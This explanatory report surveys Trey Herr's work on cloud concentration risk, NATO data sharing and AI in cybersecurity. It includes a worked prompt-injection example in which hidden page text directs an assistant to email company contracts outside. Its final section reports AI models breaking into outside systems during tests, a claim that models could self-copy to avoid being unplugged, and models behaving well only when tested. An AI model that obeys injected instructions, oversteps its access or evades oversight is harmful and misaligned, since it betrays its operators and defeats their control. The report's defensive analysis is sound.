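The other feature is delegated control and visibility, which means the customer can no longer directly control or see the systems it relies on. A company with its own data centre can, at least in theory, trace where its data goes and what would stop working if a given machine failed. A cloud customer instead has a contract with a provider, which may have subcontracted part of the work. Some financial institutions told the US Treasury that they had not known how many of a provider's data centres they relied on until something went wrong. Providers may not have a full picture either. When the American government set out a standard format for listing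 the components in software, it put off covering cloud services because the methods were not mature enough.

A shared cloud can be more reliable than the systems it replaces and still make simultaneous failures more likely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose two hospitals run independent computer systems, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year. The chance that both fail in the same year is 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. Now suppose both move to one cloud, which has a 0.2% chance of failing in a given year and would take both hospitals' systems down. Each hospital's system is then five times less likely to fail, but a joint failure is 20 times more likely.

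With separate systems, there is a 1.98% chance that exactly one hospital fails and a 0.01% chance that both do. With the cloud, there is a 0.2% chance that both fail and no chance that only one does. The cloud therefore has the lower expected harm unless a joint failure is more than about 10.4 times as bad as a single one, which is possible if each hospital counts on the other to take its emergency patients. But each hospital decides for itself, and moving to the cloud cuts its own risk by four fifths, so neither has much reason to consider the joint risk.

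This is roughly why DFRLab's four contributors wanted public oversight of the cloud as a whole. They proposed that each federal agency responsible for a critical sector open a Cloud Management Office to find out which of the sector's essential tasks run in the cloud, with which provider, and whether there is a fallback. Because the same provider serves many sectors, they also wanted Congress to set up a task force to design an oversight body for all of them, with CISA as its obvious home. The body would collect component lists and perhaps design diagrams from providers, identify the parts that the most depends on, and have them tested and strengthened. Hamin told The Record, in *Policymakers must confront cloud insecurity, new report warns*, that government still assesses individual cloud products and not the infrastructure beneath them.

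The proposal extends the "linchpin" idea from *Broken Trust*, and the information is again hard to get. Providers may regard it as a trade secret, and some of it may not exist. The four left open which providers would have to report, how often, and under what legal authority.

### The case for large providers

*Cloud Security*, a Carnegie Endowment primer published on the same day as Herr's paper, put more emphasis on the security benefits of moving to the cloud (Maurer and Hinck, 2020). Maurer and Hinck argued that most organisations can't protect themselves and that very few have security teams as good as those of the big providers. Moving to the cloud is therefore the "Fort Knox" solution, in which everyone's gold goes into one very well-guarded vault. They acknowledged that a breach of a big provider could be devastating, but in 2020 they considered this risk hypothetical, whereas the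 damage from ordinary cyberattacks was already large and growing.

Three weeks later, in *A Few Questions on Cybersecurity and the Cloud*, Herr, Hinck and Maurer (2020) agreed that moving to the cloud generally protects most organisations better, though the move itself brings a temporary risk of accidents. They also agreed that regulators should set required results and let providers decide how to meet them, because detailed design rules slow down improvements.

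The Carnegie Endowment's *Cloud as Critical Infrastructure*, an undated briefing, raises a separate objection to treating "the cloud" as critical infrastructure, a legal status that can bring extra duties and government attention. The term "cloud" covers many kinds of company and service. For example, Chicago's transport department uses Google Maps, which runs on Google Cloud, and it is unclear which of the two would be critical. A broad designation would include much that doesn't matter, while a narrow one would miss how services depend on each other. Providers might also take less care if they expect the government to rescue them. The briefing favours measurable requirements, such as a guaranteed level of monthly availability, with stricter ones for more critical uses.

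Zuo and the other three avoid part of this problem. They consider the cloud critical but do not ask for it to become a new official sector, and they would reserve the strictest rules for the most important systems. They still have to say which providers must report, which is a similar problem of scope.

### Outages in 2025 and 2026

One of the real failures since then came in October 2025, when a fault in DynamoDB, an Amazon database service, disrupted the company's whole Northern Virginia region. Providers divide a region into zones so that a failure in one does not bring down the others, but this helps little when a fault affects the whole region.

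*The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that a Microsoft outage in November 2026 affected police departments, schools, governments and the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026), apparently writing about the same event, said that a faulty update had overloaded servers and taken Microsoft's systems down worldwide for 18 hours. Haranas attributes most of the year's big outages to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems rather than attacks.

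The outage closely matches the 2023 report's description of compounded dependence. A routine mistake disrupted both a police department and an AI company, which have little in common except their supplier. This doesn't refute Maurer and Hinck, because nobody knows how many hours the same customers would have lost over the years on their own servers. The outage was also far less severe than the worst case. Maurer and Hinck cite a 2018 estimate that losing a major provider for three to six days would cost up to $15 billion.

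People who agree that relying on a few cloud providers is risky disagree about what to do. *Outage Chaos* (Mir, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls for antitrust enforcement and rules that make services work with one another, so that one company's failure does less harm. An oversight body of the kind proposed in 2023 would monitor the concentration without reducing it. In 2020, Herr considered the concentration of money and expertise in the largest firms a benefit to users, provided that outsiders could see more of how those firms make decisions.

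### Sharing intelligence within NATO

Herr's most recent work on the subject, *Fusion on paper or in practice?* (Zuber and Herr, 2026), recommends more use of the cloud. It addresses NATO's trouble responding to Russian drones, cable sabotage and jamming along its eastern border. Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud services to NATO, supported the paper.

Zuber and Herr argue that NATO has enough sensors but is too slow at combining the data they collect. The alliance has no central intelligence agency of its own, and each of its 32 members decides what to share, when and with whom. Zuber and Herr propose leaving this arrangement in place and building a federated cloud, in which each country keeps ownership and control of its data while common infrastructure labels it, processes it, combines it with other countries' data and passes on only what the owner allows. They want every new cloud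 service to meet shared NATO standards by 2029, and the alliance to complete its move to the cloud that year instead of in 2030.

Zuber and Herr's main evidence is Delta, a Ukrainian system that puts satellite images, radar and drone reports on one map. They report that it cut the time between detecting a target and engaging it from about seventy-two hours to roughly two minutes. The two-minute figure doesn't apply to every strike. A Ukrainian deputy defence minister, quoted in a footnote, explained that short-range systems near the front respond fastest, while long-range ones follow a slower and more carefully planned cycle. Zuber and Herr also say that Ukraine put speed ahead of security, which left parts of its cloud vulnerable. Ukraine's experience shows what can happen once data is in one place, but because Ukraine has a single command, it doesn't show that 32 governments will agree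 to pool their data.

A shared cloud also needs a shared view of which providers to trust. France, Germany and the United States each have their own certification scheme, and Zuber and Herr say that the differences make systems harder to connect without making them safer. They want NATO to set requirements that engineers can check rather than exclude vendors by name or country. These checks would cover who holds the encryption keys, whether records show who has opened the data, and whether the provider's staff can read it. They also want a mix of large and small providers so that no single failure stops everything, although the 2023 report warned that separate clouds may be less independent than they look.

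### Where the data is, and who controls it

Zuber and Herr rely on Brackett's *Cloudbusting* (2025), which Herr commented on in draft, for the argument about trust. Brackett criticizes governments for judging a provider by what is easy to check, such as where its headquarters or servers are, when many security flaws have nothing to do with location. For example, the security company Wiz found similar vulnerabilities in database services that Microsoft and Google had developed separately, and isolating a country's servers would not have removed them.

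Rules about location can also backfire. The Pentagon restricted who could work on its cloud systems, and Microsoft got round this with "digital escorts", people with security clearances who supervised engineers, including some in China, but did not always have the skills to understand the engineers' work. Before Russia's invasion, Ukraine suspended its rules requiring data to stay in the country and moved essential government data abroad to protect it from bombs. SC Media's *Cloud resilience model invalidated by systemic threats* (2026) describes the same problem for banks and hospitals, which have nowhere to move their data if the law keeps it in one country and the only cloud region there fails.

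Brackett prefers continuous technical checks. One is remote attestation, in which a computer produces cryptographic evidence of the software it is running. Another is confidential computing, which processes data in a sealed part of the machine. She would also require providers to share security data with governments. She wants governments that restrict providers to name the ones they exclude and give plenty of notice.

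Defenders of digital sovereignty, the idea that a country should control the technology it depends on, can reasonably reply that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are all subject to American law. The three hold about 70% of the European cloud market, according to Al-Eqtisadiah. The CLOUD Act of 2018 confirmed that American authorities can legally demand data that a provider controls, even if it is stored abroad. A company with no staff or property in a country is also hard to regulate there. Brackett answers that the Act did not remove the need for a warrant to read the content of messages, and she asks the American government to publish more about how often it requests data.

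That is unlikely to satisfy a government that is worried about the law itself. Technical protection could help, because a provider can't hand over readable data if it can't read the data itself, but Brackett concedes that the necessary hardware and software are not yet widely available or affordable. Even when they are, they will protect only secrecy, because a provider that can't read a ministry's files can still switch off the service if its own government orders it to. To guard against a shutdown, a customer needs a copy that someone else controls, though it can be kept abroad. Estonia, for example, has a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, a private cloud from which its government could keep working in a crisis.

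## How does Herr think AI changes cybersecurity, and what would make AI systems secure?

Herr's main work on AI is *AI in cyber and software security* (Hamin, Lin and Herr, 2024), an Atlantic Council brief about who gains when computers can read and write code. It focuses on generative AI (models that produce text, code, images or sound) and the software that companies build around these models.

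Defenders could use such models to find vulnerabilities before a product goes on sale, suggest safer code, search computer logs for signs of an intruder, and install patches that organisations delay. Attackers could use many of the same abilities. Hamin, Lin and Herr therefore looked for the "drivers" that make benefit or harm more likely. They found that several increase both, so a government can't simply encourage the good drivers and discourage the bad ones.

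### Why the benefits and risks come together

An AI model that finds unknown vulnerabilities can help developers patch software, but it can also help intruders break in. The model's maker can train it to refuse openly criminal requests, but an attacker can always claim to be testing their own software. Herr had raised much the same objection to export controls in 2017. He and his co-authors conclude that governments will probably have to accept this risk, measure it as it grows, and help defenders adopt the tools before attackers do.

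They use "trustworthiness" to mean how accurate, reliable and fit for purpose a model is in a given use. They consider it perhaps the largest source of benefit, because it determines how much checking people still have to do. But people who trust a model also delegate more to it, so its failures do more harm.

How much to trust an AI tool depends on the task. Suppose a tool writes 100 patches, one of which is harmful, and an engineer who spent ten minutes reviewing each patch would catch the bad one. Skipping the review saves about 17 hours. That is worth it if the bad patch misplaces a button on a website, but not if it shuts down a hospital's network, even though the tool is equally accurate in both cases. Hamin and colleagues want organisations to measure a model's performance on the specific task, decide how much failure they can tolerate on it, and compare the two.

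Openness also has benefits and risks. Models that anyone can download keep prices down, and outside researchers can test and adapt them. This helps small organisations and open-source maintainers most. But the developer can't see what people do with a downloaded model, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. In 2024 the three thought the evidence that open models add much risk needed more study, though they thought the risk might grow.

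AI has probably made attacks cheaper. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributed the low cost of recent attacks largely to widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to models. The illegal resale also shows that keeping a model closed doesn't keep criminals from using it.

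### Does AI write secure code?

Hamin and colleagues warn against assuming that it does, and cite a Stanford experiment reported in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022). In the experiment, 47 people, most of them students, worked on security-related programming tasks. Thirty-three could use an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, and 14 could not.

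According to the 2024 brief, 3% of the assisted group wrote a secure encryption function, against 22% of the others, but this mixes up two tasks. For encryption, Perry and colleagues give 21% for the assisted group and 43% for the others. For signing a message, they give 3% (one person out of 33) and 21% (three out of 14). The assisted group did worse on four of the five tasks analysed, but after adjusting for people's experience and for the number of comparisons, the gap was not statistically significant on any task.

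The result about confidence is more relevant to Herr's argument. On every task, people who had the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people who didn't, although the answers from those with the assistant were often less secure. Most of their secure answers required significant changes to the assistant's output.

More recent experiments no longer find that AI makes code worse, but they find little improvement. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) gave 159 developers a web programming task and checked the results for five common weaknesses. Among the 138 whose programs worked, the average security score out of 5 was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with the free version of Google's Gemini and 2.26 with the paid one, but the differences were not statistically significant. About 19% of the AI users stored passwords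 insecurely, compared with 40% of those working without AI. More than 90% of the programs in every group were open to cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user didn't intend.

In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 professionals do one task with GitHub's Copilot assistant and another without it. Copilot helped them write programs that worked, but did not make the programs significantly more secure. Only two of the 44 explicitly considered security in their prompts, although all of them knew that the researchers would assess it. When the researchers asked Copilot for secure code, it fixed only some of the mistakes. Newer models have replaced the ones in both experiments, so the scores don't measure what AI can write now, but developers may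 still not ask for secure code.

### Models with access to data and tools

An AI model that can open files, send email or run programs can do damage directly, beyond giving a bad answer. Hamin and colleagues see the main danger here as prompt injection, in which an AI system follows instructions in text it was supposed to treat as data, against its operator's wishes.

Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant to summarise a supplier's web page. The assistant can also read the company's files and send email. The page contains a hidden instruction, in white letters on a white background, to send the latest contracts to an outside address. The model receives the employee's request and the text of the page together, and nothing reliably marks which part it should treat as instructions. If it follows the hidden instruction, the attacker gets the contracts without stealing a password or finding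 a flaw in the email program.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan accidentally did a harmless version of this. He had hidden a message to Microsoft's Bing chatbot on his web page and forgotten about it. In 2023 he connected another model, GPT-4, to the internet and asked it about himself. The answer startled him until he remembered the message.

Prompt injection resembles the malicious picture file from the start of this account: in both, a program treats data as instructions. The developer of a picture viewer can fix it by adding the missing check, but no equally simple check exists for a sentence. An average error rate can therefore be misleading, because the patching tool in the example above failed by chance once in a hundred times, while an attacker looks for the input that makes it fail every time.

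Hamin, Lin and Herr fear that AI will have its own "Peter Principle", after the idea that organisations promote people until they reach a job they can't do. A company gives a model a small task, sees it go well, and grants it more access, until a serious failure shows that it granted too much. Good performance on the small task is weak evidence of how the model will perform with more access, partly because a model with access to valuable data attracts more skilled attackers.

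The brief recommends giving a model only as much independence as its reliability and the stakes justify, continuing to check its work, and designing the system around it with attacks on the model in mind. This is sound advice, though hard to follow without good measurements. The US National Academies' consultation *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that generative AI still comes with no clear guarantees about its behaviour, which even experts can't always predict.

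### What governments could do

Hamin and colleagues look for measures that reduce risk without losing much of the benefit. They see few legitimate reasons to use AI to imitate a person without disclosing it, so a disclosure rule would place little burden on honest users. Criminals will ignore such a rule, as they ignore export licences, so the three also want public research into watermarks for AI-generated content and into ways for phone and video-call companies to detect fakes.

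They also favour education, because a course that teaches developers to use AI can also teach them to review its code and watch for prompt injection. Better measurement of trustworthiness would help users choose suitable tasks and give governments criteria to write into standards for high-risk uses. Measurement is probably the most important of these proposals, because people can't be taught how far to trust a model until someone has measured how trustworthy it is, and developers themselves learn what current models can do largely by testing them.

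The last part of the brief is about who should bear the risk. AI companies are under pressure to recoup large investments by selling products, whatever their shortcomings, and customers bear much of the cost when those products fail. Herr and his co-authors suggest making the companies pay more of the cost of measuring and reducing risk, and think AI might be a chance to settle the decades-old argument over software liability. They do not say what a company should be liable for. In the case of the stolen contracts, the model's developer, the firm that connected the model to email and the customer who gave it access to the files all contributed to the theft.

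### Attackers and defenders in 2026

According to the brief, hackers were already using AI, but it was not clear that this had made them much more capable. The brief listed three developments that would be more serious: impersonations good enough for highly sophisticated fraud, models better than people at finding and exploiting unknown vulnerabilities, and agents that carry out several stages of an attack without human help.

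AI has most clearly changed the discovery of vulnerabilities, and it now finds far more of them than human researchers did. The brief quoted Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, which wrote in June 2024 that AI tools needed substantial progress before they would matter much to such researchers' daily work. In November 2026, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that large vendors were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* credits one Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, with finding thousands of serious vulnerabilities.

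Criminals and state-sponsored groups are also already using AI agents to attack real targets. Martin says one hacking framework, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission in October 2026. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, a test with no planted flaw. The NCSC then published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on December 1.

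So far these agents have mostly made old kinds of attack faster, cheaper and more thorough. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses the agents exploited was new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. The agents are also noisy and so easy to detect, though later versions may not be.

The evidence on impersonation is weaker. The National Academies list social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access, among the tasks AI can speed up, but that does not establish that victims can no longer tell a fake from a real person.

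According to the consultation, AI is likely to favour attackers in the near term and perhaps defenders later. Attackers can use it to speed up reconnaissance and the search for vulnerabilities, while defenders have to confirm that an alert is real, coordinate several teams and install patches without breaking anything. The brief's idea of trustworthiness helps to explain the difference. An attacker can use an unreliable agent because they lose little when an attempt fails and have many other targets. A defender who lets an unreliable agent disconnect machines may cause the outage that the attacker wanted. David Chismon of the NCSC also expects attackers to benefit more at first, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

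This complicates the brief's advice that defenders should adopt AI before attackers do. The advice is right, but Herr's 2017 warning about speeding up only one stage still applies, and many of the cheapest improvements don't involve AI. Restricting access to the best models may give defenders more time, but the National Academies doubt that such limits will last, which is consistent with Herr's earlier scepticism about controlling the spread of malware.

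### Flaws in the clouds that run AI

Attackers can also steal or sabotage AI models, and most leading models run on rented computers. *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* (Brackett, 2026) examines how people find, disclose and fix flaws in those systems. Herr gave feedback on the brief but did not co-author it.

When someone discloses a flaw in ordinary software, it usually gets a CVE number, an identifier that lets everyone refer to the same problem. NIST adds details in a public database, which held 339,010 vulnerabilities in March 2026. CISA keeps a list of 1,551 that attackers are known to have used, so that organisations can fix those first.

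Many cloud flaws never enter this system. If a provider can fix a flaw without customers having to do anything, it often doesn't assign a number or notify the public. Microsoft and Google said in 2024 that they would issue numbers for critical flaws, but each company decides what counts as critical. A flaw without a number can't go on CISA's list, even if attackers are using it.

Brackett argues that customers benefit from hearing about a cloud flaw even after it has been fixed, because different clouds often share components and designs, so a flaw in one may be present in others, and nobody systematically checks. In July 2025, for example, Wiz disclosed a flaw in an Nvidia toolkit for containers, the sealed-off packages in which cloud customers run programs. An attacker could use the flaw to break out of a container, and it affected customers whichever provider they used. Companies that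 pay researchers for reports of flaws don't have to publish what they learn. Google's cloud program alone paid about $3.6 million for such reports in a year.

Brackett thinks AI makes a cloud breach more serious because one account may hold both a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its training data. Specialised chips are scarce, so some developers may accept weaker security to get them sooner, or rent from new providers with less experienced security teams.

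Brackett wants the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director to lead a public system for sharing data on cloud vulnerabilities, giving priority to those that several providers have in common. She also wants Congress to restore the Cyber Safety Review Board and give it the power to demand evidence. The board investigated a 2023 compromise of Microsoft's email service before the government dissolved it in early 2025. More disclosure would add to NIST's workload, and its backlog was already growing after submissions rose 32% in 2024, so her plan depends on the steady funding she also requests.

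### The case for patience

Herr commented on the wider AI boom in February 2025, in the Atlantic Council's *What's missing from the AI debate?* He thought the many commentators who treated DeepSeek's new model as a turning point were reading too much into one event. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had trained a strong model with much less computing power than its competitors used.

Herr calls AI a "systems problem". A model's performance depends on chips, the connections between them, memory, training methods, data and the way a company deploys the result. A change in one affects the others, so a faster chip may only move the bottleneck to the network. More computing power doesn't always produce a better model, and no single measure shows who is ahead.

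Herr also saw a bubble in AI that was intellectual and political as well as financial. About half of all new venture capital in 2024 went to AI and related companies, and investors, executives and commentators all had reasons to keep the excitement going. He was especially doubtful about an AI "arms race" between countries. The metaphor assumes that participants agree on how to use the weapons, but AI is a mixture of commercial products, software and research with no single goal. He argued that being first gives little lasting advantage.

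Later events support part of this. AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026, as they might after a bubble, though share prices are a poor guide to whether a technology works. The abilities that worry defenders have also spread quickly. According to commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, OpenAI and the Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group have both developed systems comparable to Anthropic's Mythos.

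His suspicion of urgency looks less justified in cybersecurity. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform attack and defence within months. A lead of a few months may not last, but it can give defenders time to patch a bank's software or attackers time to break into it. The brief Herr co-wrote six months before the essay recommended this kind of race between defenders and attackers. If progress is as hard to predict as he says, it may come sooner than expected, which is a reason to prepare early. His advice suits investors and grand strategists better than the people who patch a company's software.

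### Alignment and loss of control

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. The 2024 brief comes close to discussing it once, in a list of risks that includes outputs that "misalign with the goals or needs of their human operators". Its examples are insecure code, the results of prompt injection and unsafe decisions. Neither the brief nor the 2025 essay discusses whether people could lose control of an AI system or gives Herr's position on alignment in that wider sense. The Atlantic Council published reactions to an executive order on AI in June 2026 and to proposals for an AI slowdown that September, but its publications page credits both only to "Atlantic Council experts", so they are not evidence of Herr's view.

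AI alignment has become harder to separate from Herr's own subject, cybersecurity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examined cases in which the company's models had broken into real outside systems during tests. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, describes how security specialists responded to these and similar incidents at other companies. Matt Hartman, a former CISA official, recommended monitoring agents, limiting their permissions and detecting unusual behaviour. Herr and his co-authors proposed similar measures in 2024. These measures help whether or not an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving.

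The specialists disagreed sharply with Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety. Coxon said that people could not unplug an advanced model because it would copy itself to thousands of computers. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, replied that the best models need what are in effect supercomputers, which exist almost only in data centres. This is a strong argument against a model hiding on ordinary computers, but a weaker one against a model gaining access to another data centre, which depends partly on the cloud security that Brackett describes.

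Herr and his co-authors want organisations to measure how a model performs and trust it accordingly. That works if the model behaves in use as it did in the test, but organisations would place too much trust in a model that behaved well only when it detected a test. Better permissions would only partly fix this weakness in Herr's approach.
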